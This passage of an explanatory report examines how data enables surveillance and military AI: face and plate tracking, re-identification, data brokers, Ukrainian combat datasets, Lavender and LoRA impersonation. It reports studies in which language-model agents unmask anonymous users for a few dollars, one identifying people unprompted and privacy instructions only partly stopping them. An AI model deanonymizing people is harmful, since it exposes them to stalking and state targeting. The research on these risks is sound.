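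ICE also plans to extend face search to local police, and once the database exists, giving another department access costs almost nothing. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that more than a thousand agencies could receive an app that checks a person's immigration status. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the number at over 1,200 departments in 32 states and reports that the app relies on a government database of 250 million entries. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, found that some local forces had access by June.

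A wrong match can remain in a database after the search that produced it. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* page mentions a case in which some results showed a different man and his family, and internal Homeland Security databases then linked those pictures to a person named Sant. If a later search uses such a link as established fact, the mistake is part of the gallery, and even a more accurate model will reproduce it.

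### Licence-plate networks

Tracking a car requires even less from a model than tracking a face. A licence plate is a short string of characters designed to be legible and unique, so a small model can read it, and the vehicle register links it to an owner. Each reading adds a row to a database with the plate, place and time.

Police use these rows in two ways. When a car passes, the system immediately compares its plate with a "hotlist" of vehicles that police are looking for or want to watch (Maass, 2026, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*). Officers can also search the stored readings later to see where a car has been, which requires keeping records of every driver, including those who were of no interest at the time.

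One town's cameras show when a car entered and left. Flock, the most prominent seller of plate readers in the United States, lets police departments share their readings with departments elsewhere, and the combined records can follow a car across the country. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes the result as a nationwide surveillance system that works without warrants. In May 2025, journalists learned that local officers were running national searches for ICE. A town that bought cameras to find stolen cars could end up supplying data for deportations, even though the cameras and their software had not changed.

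Police have since begun to use the records to choose whom to stop. In October 2026 the ACLU warned that agencies were flagging drivers for "suspicious" travel patterns without suspecting them of any particular crime. Its main example, recounted in *Police Are Using AI to Pull Over Drivers for ‘Suspicious’ Behavior* (Gil, 2026), is Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties from Virginia who was driving to Florida in September 2025 after a road trip through Oregon, Texas and Louisiana. An officer pulled her over, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane, then questioned her about her travels and asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans. One stop can't establish how often such flags are wrong, but it illustrates how the inference from a route can be mistaken even when the cameras read every plate correctly.

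American courts have started to focus on access to the records. A federal judge found that police violated a driver's constitutional protection against unreasonable searches by querying Flock's system without a warrant, and called the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance", as Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reported in October. Because the ruling concerns the query, it would apply regardless of the size of the model that reads the plates.

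## What can models infer from location trails and personal records?

A licence-plate reading identifies the car's owner, while a phone's location trail usually carries only a code for the device. Re-identification, which means linking such records back to the people they describe, takes little information, even though companies that sell location trails often call them anonymous.

### How few facts single out one person

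Information theory measures the information needed to identify a person in bits. Each bit halves the number of people who fit a description. Singling out one of the 340 million people in the United States takes log2(340,000,000) = 28.3 bits, because halving that population 28 times leaves about one person. A fact true of a fraction p of the population supplies log2(1/p) bits, so rarer facts narrow the search more.

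Suppose someone knows three places where a person's phone has been. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Observation | People who still fit | Bits supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340 million | 0 |
| Near one phone mast at 3 a.m. | 3,400 | 16.6 |
| Near a mast across the city at 11 a.m. | 34 | 6.6 |
| Near a sports ground on Thursday evening | 1 | 5.1 |

The three observations supply 28.3 bits, which is just enough. Observations help most when they are hard to predict from one another. A second night near the first mast would have added almost nothing, because most people who sleep in a place on Monday also sleep there on Tuesday.

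The same arithmetic applies to ordinary personal details. A person's sex supplies 1 bit, a date of birth supplies 14.8 bits if ages are spread evenly over 80 years, and a US postcode with 10,000 residents supplies 15.1. The total is 30.9 bits, more than is needed to identify one person in the US. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that these three details single out 87 per cent of Americans.

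### The mobile-phone study and the objection to it

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea on fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records came from a small European country in 2006 and 2007, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Unique in the crowd*. They contained no names and gave each position only as the nearest mast and each time only to the hour. The researchers drew random points from one person's trail and checked whether anyone else's trail contained the same points. Four points were enough to single out 95 per cent of people.

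Blurring the data helped little, because the share of unique trails fell with only roughly the one-tenth power of the resolution. By that rule, making the data ten times coarser would multiply the share by 10^(-0.1), or about 0.79, so most trails would still be unique.

To link a unique trail to a name, someone has to know where a particular person was at a few of the recorded times, perhaps from posts with a location attached or from having seen the person make a call. The test assumes that this knowledge is exact, but a colleague may misremember the day.

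Other researchers objected that the dataset was too small, because more people share any given set of points in a larger crowd. El Emam and colleagues estimated that four points would single out only about 1 per cent of 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye checked this estimate against real data in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021). El Emam's method treats everyone as either unique or identical to exactly one other person. Given the figures for 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30 per cent of a million people, but the true figure was about 70 per cent.

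Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that four location points single out 93 per cent of people in a population of 60 million. That estimate comes from a statistical model, and different assumptions about how people move can lower it considerably. They also prove a minimum of 22 per cent, which rises to 87 per cent with a fifth point. The proof assumes that people move independently, which is untrue of couples and families, though the researchers consider the effect negligible in a large dataset. A large population does offer some protection, but a fifth point removes most of it.

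### Language models that unmask anonymous accounts

Matching location trails is easy to automate because every record has the same columns. Forum posts and interviews don't have this structure, so until recently a person had to read them. Language-model agents, which can run programs and search the web, can now do much of this reading.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They tested whether an older method and AI agents could find a person among 1,000 anonymous users from a few of that person's ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates. Experts had tuned the older method's formula by hand, while the agents received only general instructions. The table shows the percentage of people each method found, using the better of two settings for the older one.

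| Ratings known | Older method | GPT-5 agent | Claude 4.5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 4 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 53.3 |

With two ratings, GPT-5 beats the old formula by 19 percentage points. But giving the old formula two more ratings improves its result by 32 points, so here a little more data helped more than a much more advanced model. With eight ratings, the choice of method hardly matters.

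Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL published in 2006. The agent had no list of candidates, so it had to search the web, and it found 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm. The researchers had chosen histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, so a random sample would probably have yielded fewer. In a separate set of constructed cases, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20, even though the task did not ask it to identify anyone.

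In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts. It named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users had never tried to hide their identities, and the researchers concede that such users are much easier to identify than most anonymous ones.

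A second experiment started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the matching accounts among about 89,000. With the system set so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, it found 45.1 per cent of the accounts, while an adaptation of the Netflix formula found 0.1 per cent. More compute helped, as letting the final model reason for longer raised the share found from 36.0 to 45.1 per cent. The amount of text mattered even more in a test that matched film fans across Reddit forums. At 90 per cent precision, the system found 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

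*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far such results apply to ordinary people. Wen and Li had a language model write 822 fictional interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had taken questions on Reddit. The five strongest configurations, two of which used open-weight models, identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Among 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent, though there may be others, since no answer key exists. The people behind the fictional interviews had an unusually large public presence, whereas many of the real interviewees have left far less for an agent to find.

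Finding the right page was the difficult step. Once the person appeared in the search results, the agents identified them in more than 88 per cent of cases. Without web search, three open-weight models still identified 15 to 28 per cent of the people from what they had learned in training, so cutting off search would not remove the ability entirely.

The obvious defences performed poorly. At least one model still identified 85.3 per cent of a sample of identifiable interviews after the names of people, places and organisations were masked. Instructing the models to respect privacy cut the rate from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent, but the agent had already found the name in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld it.

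### Small models trained on life histories

Re-identification recovers a fact that already exists somewhere. Other models use records to predict what will happen to a person, and two of the best known are tiny.

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on Danish government registers. Each job, salary payment, move or hospital diagnosis became a short "sentence", and a person's sentences, in date order, formed a life story. The model learned to fill in hidden parts of these stories, as a language model learns to fill in missing words. It had only 8.4 million parameters, and its training data covered about 2.28 million people from 2008 to 2015. Even if every story had reached the maximum length of 2,560 tokens, 30 passes through the data would have taken roughly 9 × 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth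 of the EU's threshold.

The main test was to predict which adults aged 55 or younger would die within four years. The score below averages the accuracy for those who died and the accuracy for those who survived, so guessing earns 50 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Records used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 8.4 million | Full life story | 78.8% |
| Smaller neural network | 1.5 million | Full life story | 77.8% |
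| Simple regression | 2,000 | Counts of each kind of event | 63.9% |
| Life table | 3 | Age and sex | 55.5% |

A network less than a fifth the size of life2vec scored one percentage point lower, while a model given only age and sex scored 23 points lower. The comparison is imperfect because the simplest models also had the fewest parameters, but any laptop can run all four. Savcisens and colleagues attribute much of life2vec's versatility to the dataset. They call the model a research prototype, warn against assuming that it works outside Denmark and stress that Danish rules forbid using it for decisions about individuals. The records remain inside the national statistics office, which logs every use.

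Delphi-2M applies a similar design to illness. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on the medical histories of 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. It estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Given one person who goes on to get a disease and a comparable person who does not, it assigns the higher risk to the first person 76 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure falls to 70 per cent for predictions ten years ahead, and to 67 per cent on the records of 1.93 million Danes.

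Delphi-2M has 2.2 million parameters because the researchers tested other sizes and found that about 2 million worked best for their data. Beyond that size, only data from more patients would have improved the model. It is as clear an example of a data-limited model as any in the research.

The model's predictions for any one person are weak. When it simulated people's lives from the age of 60, it got 17 per cent of the diagnoses in the first year right, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for a guess from age and sex. A single blood test predicts diabetes better than the model does. Shmatko and colleagues also warn that the volunteers were wealthier and more often white than the British population, and that the model picked up quirks of record-keeping. For example, it predicts an eightfold higher rate of blood poisoning for people with any hospital record, partly because doctors diagnose the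 condition in hospitals. *LifeSentence* (2026), a newer model of whole life histories, correctly predicts both the type of a person's next life event and their age when it happens only 35.3 per cent of the time, though that is three times the rate of the closest earlier deep-learning system.

These are benign research models, and the harm would come from applying such predictions to named people. An insurer could charge an applicant more because of a poor forecast, or an employer could reject someone likely to need long sick leave. A government could withhold a passport from a citizen likely to emigrate, which life2vec also predicts. Errors would be common. Suppose that one person in 100 dies within four years, and that a model flags 79 per cent of those who will die and 21 per cent of those who will not. Only about 4 in every 100 people it flags would die in that time. An insurer might still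 profit, since it needs to be right only on average, but most of the people it charged more would survive the four years.

An operator of such a system needs many people's histories to train the model and one person's history to make a prediction about that person. Keeping that person's history private protects them even if the model is public. Restricting the training data is harder than it looks, because artificial records can partly replace real ones. Shmatko and colleagues trained another version of Delphi-2M entirely on records of invented patients that the original had generated, and it scored 74 per cent. Publishing artificial records may therefore protect the real patients' privacy while still letting others train a model with most of the original's predictive ability.

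### What data brokers sell

Few people can access a national statistics office's records, but commercial data brokers sell detailed records to almost anyone. *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), by Justin Sherman and colleagues at Duke University, describes buying records on serving members of the armed forces, veterans and their families for as little as 12 cents a person. The records named people and included details of their health, finances and religion. The team placed some orders from a web address ending in .asia to see whether brokers would sell to a buyer who appeared to be abroad, and brokers did. Brokers also offered location data, which the team did not buy.

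At 12 cents each, a million records would cost $120,000. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^25 operations at $7 million, which would buy 58 million records. Another 2023 Duke study found brokers selling data on Americans' mental health at prices from $275 for 5,000 aggregated records to $100,000 a year for a subscription.

Location trails are valuable because much can be inferred from them. A phone's usual position at night gives a home address, and its position on weekdays a workplace. Farzanehfar and colleagues list studies that also inferred income, age, sleeping hours and friendships from such data. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercially available data from the dating app Grindr to trace one phone to a senior official of the US bishops' conference, who resigned. The tracing required a dataset and some patient matching, but no large model.

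### Purchased records and the Pentagon dispute

The work of matching records by hand used to limit how many people anyone could investigate. A buyer with a million location trails still needed analysts to identify whose they were, compare them with other files and write up the results. General language models can do each of these jobs. They can read free text such as posts and case notes, connect two files that spell a name differently, and turn thousands of rows into a page about one person. Lermen and colleagues argue that models lower the cost of an investigation more than they extend what is possible, since their system used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice. At their price of $1 to $4 a person, investigating a million people would cost $1 million to $4 million, though they tested their system on forum posts and not a broker's files.

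This prospect was part of a public dispute in February 2026. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks, insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, he argued, but powerful AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". Combining records in this way is derivation in Gupta and colleagues' sense, applied to an entire population.

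The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, repeated that it would accept only terms that allowed all lawful use, as PPC Land reported. On this view, a supplier's contract should not add to the limits that the law sets on the military. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. New contract language "made virtually no progress" on either of Anthropic's exceptions, according to a company statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The administration then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei noted had previously been reserved for US adversaries.

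OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes" but ruled out unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. Critics told Fortune (2026) that this offered little protection because the government could change the policies that define what is lawful. On 2 March the company announced additional terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains that the new terms bar domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

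The new terms prohibit "deliberate" tracking and "intentional" surveillance, and a critic in Tech Policy Press argued that those two qualifiers could make the promise much weaker. If an analyst asked a model to look for foreign agents in purchased location data for every phone in Washington, the model would have to examine the movements of hundreds of thousands of Americans, yet the Pentagon could maintain that it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

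In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Government lawyers had argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. The ruling did not decide whether the military may use AI to analyse purchased records of Americans.

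Some parts of this fear have stronger evidence than others. Experiments have measured how well agents identify people who left many public traces. The sale of detailed personal records is well documented, and so is some use of them against individuals. In this dispute, mass analysis of such records by language models is still conjecture. Amodei described what the technology makes possible but cited no instance of the government doing it. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, likewise warned of a tool that "could be turned on Americans". Secrecy makes such a programme hard to rule out, but it is not evidence that one exists.

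Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to prevent this use by setting conditions on their models, but the records stayed on sale. Such conditions bind only customers who need that company's model. Two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's test used open-weight models, which an agency could run on its own computers without agreeing to either company's surveillance clause.

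## How do battlefield footage, satellite imagery and intercepts make military models effective?

Data brokers sell data on civilians' movements to almost anyone, but there is no comparable market for labelled pictures of howitzers under camouflage nets. An army has to collect those pictures itself by flying cameras over an enemy that is trying to hide. The models trained on these pictures are small.

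### Small detectors, scarce pictures

A detector is a neural network that draws a box around each object it recognises in an image and attaches a label, such as "tank", with a confidence score. To train one, people must first draw and label boxes by hand on many images. A strike drone has to run the detector on board, because jamming can cut its radio link to a larger computer.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, based on dozens of interviews, describes computing modules, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that Ukrainian firms attach to drones. One company, The Fourth Law, makes a guidance module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. Developers train small models on small datasets so that the models fit on the modules' chips and are quick to update.

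The makers don't publish their training compute, but it can be estimated. Suppose a detector needs 10 billion operations to process one image, which is typical of small open-source designs, and is trained on 5 million images, 100 times each. Tripling the operations to account for training, as in the face-recognition estimate, gives 10^10 × 3 × 5 × 10^6 × 100 = 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/670,000 of the EU's threshold. The EU's AI Act would not apply anyway, since it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

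Suitable pictures are harder to get. Web photographs of tanks usually show the whole vehicle from the side in daylight. In drone footage, a tank is a few dozen pixels viewed from above, perhaps through smoke or under branches, and what looks like a tank may be an inflatable decoy.

A dataset can be useful in only a narrow range of conditions, as the work of Avengers, a team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, shows. CSIS reports that in 2022 no commercial product could pick out Russian equipment in drone footage. The team began by labelling footage from fixed cameras along main roads and training models on it to recognise passing Russian vehicles. When Russian forces withdrew from the north of the country, their columns stopped using those roads, and the footage and models lost much of their value. The team switched to drone video, which had different angles, resolutions and object sizes, so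 they had to label a new dataset.

Avengers also found that several small models, each trained on footage from a particular kind of drone or satellite, were much more accurate than one comprehensive model. CSIS gives no scores for this comparison, so it counts as practitioners' experience rather than a measurement.

Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their noise, is a better indication that data are the bottleneck. Its stations cost about $500 each. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, the computers and the method are already in place, but the team needs about a week to record enough of the drone's sound to train the model. The team then updates every station remotely.

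### Ukraine's annotated footage

Gizmodo's *Ukraine is using millions of hours of drone footage to train AI* describes OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathered the feeds of many drone crews on one screen. It had collected 2 million hours of video and was adding more than six terabytes a day.

Labelled video is far rarer. Avengers Labs, the platform that grew out of the Avengers team's work, has 5 million annotated frames, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, a page from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would last about 46 hours. The two collections are separate, but the gap between 46 hours and 2 million gives an idea of how little of a war's footage anyone has had time to label. (Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a sensible team would label only a small fraction in any case.)

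The frames come mostly from DELTA, the army's digital map of the battlefield, and show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Volunteers and private companies helped draw the boxes, following written standards that cover details such as resolution and season. The team set aside a separate collection for testing, which includes pictures of a given model of tank in other colours, in bushes, under camouflage and behind anti-drone nets.

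The ministry says private companies would find it virtually impossible to build a dataset of this size and quality, but it also licenses the dataset and so has an interest in that judgement. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, concentrates on aerial targets. It runs on software from the American company Palantir and holds ordinary and thermal images of attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, according to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. By June 2026 more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using it, the ministry reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

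### Who may train on it

In March 2026 the Ukrainian government adopted a resolution that opened its battlefield data to companies and allied countries. In *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (April 2026), Steckler and Winter-Levy see this as turning data into strategic leverage. Ukraine can't match its allies' spending on chips, but it has data they can't buy elsewhere.

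A company that applies for access to Avengers Labs must have no owners or managers tied to Russia, no business there, no sanctions against it and no operations in occupied territory. Approved developers train their models on the platform "without direct access to sensitive databases", according to *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. For example, a drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own drone's altitude and camera type, and train on it inside the protected system.

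In April, Germany reached an agreement on data from DELTA and other systems. Britain followed on 24 August as the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers Labs itself (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). In return, Britain offered help from its universities, researchers and technology companies. The two governments announced the terms a month later (Livingstone, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). Ukraine removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. British firms work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. Britain's defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially for drones that must operate without communications or satellite navigation.

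These conditions protect the pictures better than they protect the capability gained by training on them. A company that trains a detector on the platform can presumably take the detector away, since it has to install it on a drone. Developers encrypt the software on the drone. According to CSIS, an enemy who captures a drone can copy its hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted software.

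Battlefield data can also be used for purposes other than the original one. The British government's first pilot project turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that will guard a defence site against "protestors and hostile actors", according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The government says the project combines Ukrainian data with British technology, but does not explain which data. Aerial footage of tanks would be little help in recognising footsteps above a cable, so this pilot is weak evidence that the technology needed the footage. Another pilot concerns low-power chips for drones, which is a problem of computing hardware. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain is also considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions".

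Other armies are building their own collections. NATO and Ukrainian users can draw on a training dataset that has gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage, Zavadska reported in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (2026). In October Russia's defence ministry announced a similar service, with video from its own drones and a standard system of labels. More than 40 organisations had joined, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. Russia therefore has footage to train on even if Ukraine's restrictions keep Ukrainian footage from it. The restrictions matter more for groups and countries that aren't fighting a war and can't collect such footage themselves. In MIT Technology Review's *Data from drones in Ukraine is fueling a new Wild West marketplace*, the writer Cory Alpert argued that no regulator oversees the trade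 in this data and that a country fighting for its existence should not be left to fill the gap.

### What the strike figures measure

The most widely repeated figure is a rise in the strike success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Breaking Defense (2025) attributed the rise to retraining publicly available models on combat data, but the CSIS report attributes it to autonomous navigation.

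These systems take over the last part of the flight. A pilot finds the target on a screen and locks on to it, and the software keeps the drone pointed at that patch of the image until impact. Portable jammers typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle. A drone that has locked on from further away can fly through this zone without its pilot. The software has to follow a moving shape, but it does not necessarily have to identify the shape as a tank. Such a tracker could raise the success rate a great deal without being trained on any combat images.

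The size of the gain is uncertain as well. CSIS took its figures from interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers, not from a trial comparing similar crews and targets with and without the software. Operators also told CSIS that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as theirs, less than the three to four times in the headlines. A "successful" strike can also mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target, which may disable a vehicle without destroying it.

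The Ukrainian ministry's main figure measures effectiveness more directly. The ministry says its detection system, trained on the Avengers dataset, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. But it does not give the number of false alarms, and a detector that flagged almost everything would find most targets and still be useless. It is also unclear how anyone counted the targets the system missed, since human analysts overlook some too.

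False alarms will matter more as drones act with less supervision. In early 2025 CSIS found that people still decided whether to attack. The ministry's 2026 description of Avengers Labs includes drones that enter an assigned area, find a target by themselves and "act in accordance with the mission logic".

A developer can apparently build a basic detector without privileged combat footage. The Ukrainian company ZIR trained its targeting kit on open-source data, and says the kit recognises infantry, cars, artillery and tanks and locks on from a kilometre away. But CSIS reports that models need continual retraining on fresh combat data because each side keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. An army's private collection probably helps most with these difficult and recent cases.

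A fair test of the combat frames' value would be to train the same detector with and without them and compare the results on the Avengers team's camouflaged test pictures. None of the figures above comes from such a comparison. The Ukrainian case is good evidence that labelled combat footage is scarce and that armies want it, but much weaker evidence of how many extra hits it produces.

### Lavender

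Israel's army has used a model called Lavender to look for people, rather than for shapes as a detector does, according to an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The investigation drew on testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, all involved in the war in Gaza. The Guardian published its own account of the same testimony.

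By their account, Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Developers trained it on information about known militants, and it searched for similar patterns in surveillance records of the whole population. Suspicious signs included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

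Officers checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then approved wide use of the list. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of the people listed had no such connection. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Two sources described rules that allowed the army to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant.

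The army denied the central claim, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that it weighs the expected harm to civilians for each strike. No outsider has inspected the system, so the figures for its error rate and the number of people it marked depend on the officers' testimony.

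If the officers are right, surveillance data were the scarce input. Statistical scoring is an old technique that needs little computing power, but nobody could have scored two million people without records of their calls, contacts and movements. More data would not have corrected the labels, however. A source who worked with the data scientists said that they had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry among the training examples, although he did not regard those employees as militants. A model trained on these examples learns to mark people who communicate like civil servants. The death toll also depended on choices unrelated to data, such as the score at which someone became a target, the 20-second check and the number of civilian deaths the army would accept.

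### A language model trained on intercepts

In March 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian communications. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist, had said publicly at a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv that the project tried to gather all the Arabic text the state had ever had. Three former officials confirmed that the model existed.

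The unit used intercepts because it couldn't find enough dialectal Arabic elsewhere, which is unusually clear evidence of a data shortage. Commercial models of the time had learned Arabic mainly from the web, where most of it is formal and written. People in Gaza and the West Bank speak and text in dialect, and according to one source, transcripts of private calls don't exist online in the quantity a model needs. The unit could rent chips or use existing model designs, but only an agency that had listened to a population for years would have this text.

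The model's practical effect is unknown. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not confirm whether the army had deployed it. The army declined to answer questions about it and said only that it uses various intelligence methods to stop terrorist activity.

Processing intercepts does not always require such a model. Ukraine's military works with Griselda, a system that transcribes intercepted Russian calls, extracts names and places and puts them on a map. Its founder told CSIS that the system cuts human labour by 99 per cent. Ukraine already had the recordings but lacked people to listen to them.

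### Microsoft withdraws its services

Recordings of a whole population take up a lot of space, which gave an outside company some power over them. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had kept recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. The archive had reached 11,500 terabytes, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, much of it in a data centre in the Netherlands. The army denied that Microsoft was working with it on storing or processing data.

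Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. He said it had disabled a set of services for a unit of the defence ministry. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft relied on its own business records to do this. It did not need to judge any model, and it did not read its customer's files. The archive could grow for three years because cloud companies promise not to look at what customers store. Microsoft says it did not know what was in the space it had sold, and it acted only after journalists had found out.

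The withdrawal also came too late to deprive the unit of the data. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Its sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Cutting off storage can interrupt a surveillance system and make it more expensive, but a customer who has time to copy the files keeps the capability.

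### Satellite imagery

Satellite pictures can serve as training data for detectors or as reference data, which is how Ukraine's long-range drones use them. Russian jamming blocks satellite navigation, so, as CSIS describes, an onboard computer compares the ground below with stored satellite and terrain images to work out where the drone is. A route may contain more than 1,000 waypoints. The matching software is modest, but it cannot work without pictures of the route. These pictures are not scarce, however, because several companies sell them and the landscape changes slowly.

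In 1996 the United States tried to make detailed satellite images of Israel scarce. The Kyl–Bingaman Amendment prohibited American companies from selling images of the country more detailed than those available from foreign commercial sources. In practice regulators set the limit at 2 metres, meaning that each pixel covered a square of ground 2 metres wide. At that resolution, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide fills about 6 pixels, too few to tell it from a lorry. At a resolution of 0.4 metres, the same tank fills about 150 pixels.

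The law tied its limit to what foreign companies sold, so the limit could loosen as their images improved. By the early 2010s the French Pléiades satellites offered images at 0.5 metres, but American companies could still sell only the blurred version. Two Oxford archaeologists, Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley, argued in 2018 that the restriction was no longer justified. In 2020 the American regulator moved the limit to 0.4 metres. For nearly a decade the rule had mainly restricted American sellers and the researchers who relied on them.

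Restricting access to new satellite images can still limit a military that keeps its old ones. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to a US-funded portal of commercial imagery, then restored it days later. Ukraine kept the images it had already downloaded, which could still guide a drone over unchanged countryside. But they couldn't show the new position of an air-defence battery, which can move within hours.

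## How do a few images or recordings of one person become an impersonation tool?

Someone who wants fake photographs of a particular woman may need only twenty pictures of her, because a company has already paid to train a model that can draw almost anyone. By comparison, an army that wants a model to recognise howitzers needs thousands of labelled frames of them.

An image model learns from billions of captioned pictures what faces, clothes, rooms and daylight look like. It can't draw a private person whose photographs weren't in its training data, because a person's face, like their birthday, can't be worked out from general knowledge. The user's pictures supply that missing information. Similarly, a company trains a speech model to speak, and the user adds a recording of one person's voice.

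### How a small adapter changes a large model

People who make these fakes on their own computers mostly use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced as a cheap way to fine-tune language models. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Suppose a matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It turns a list x of 4,096 numbers into a new list, Wx. Full fine-tuning can change every number in the grid, and there are 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 of them. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

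output = Wx + BAx

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many as W.

A condenses the input to eight numbers, and B turns those into 4,096 corrections. The adapter can therefore respond to only eight features of the input at this point in the network. That is often enough to adjust a model that already generates good images, but far too few to learn image generation from scratch.

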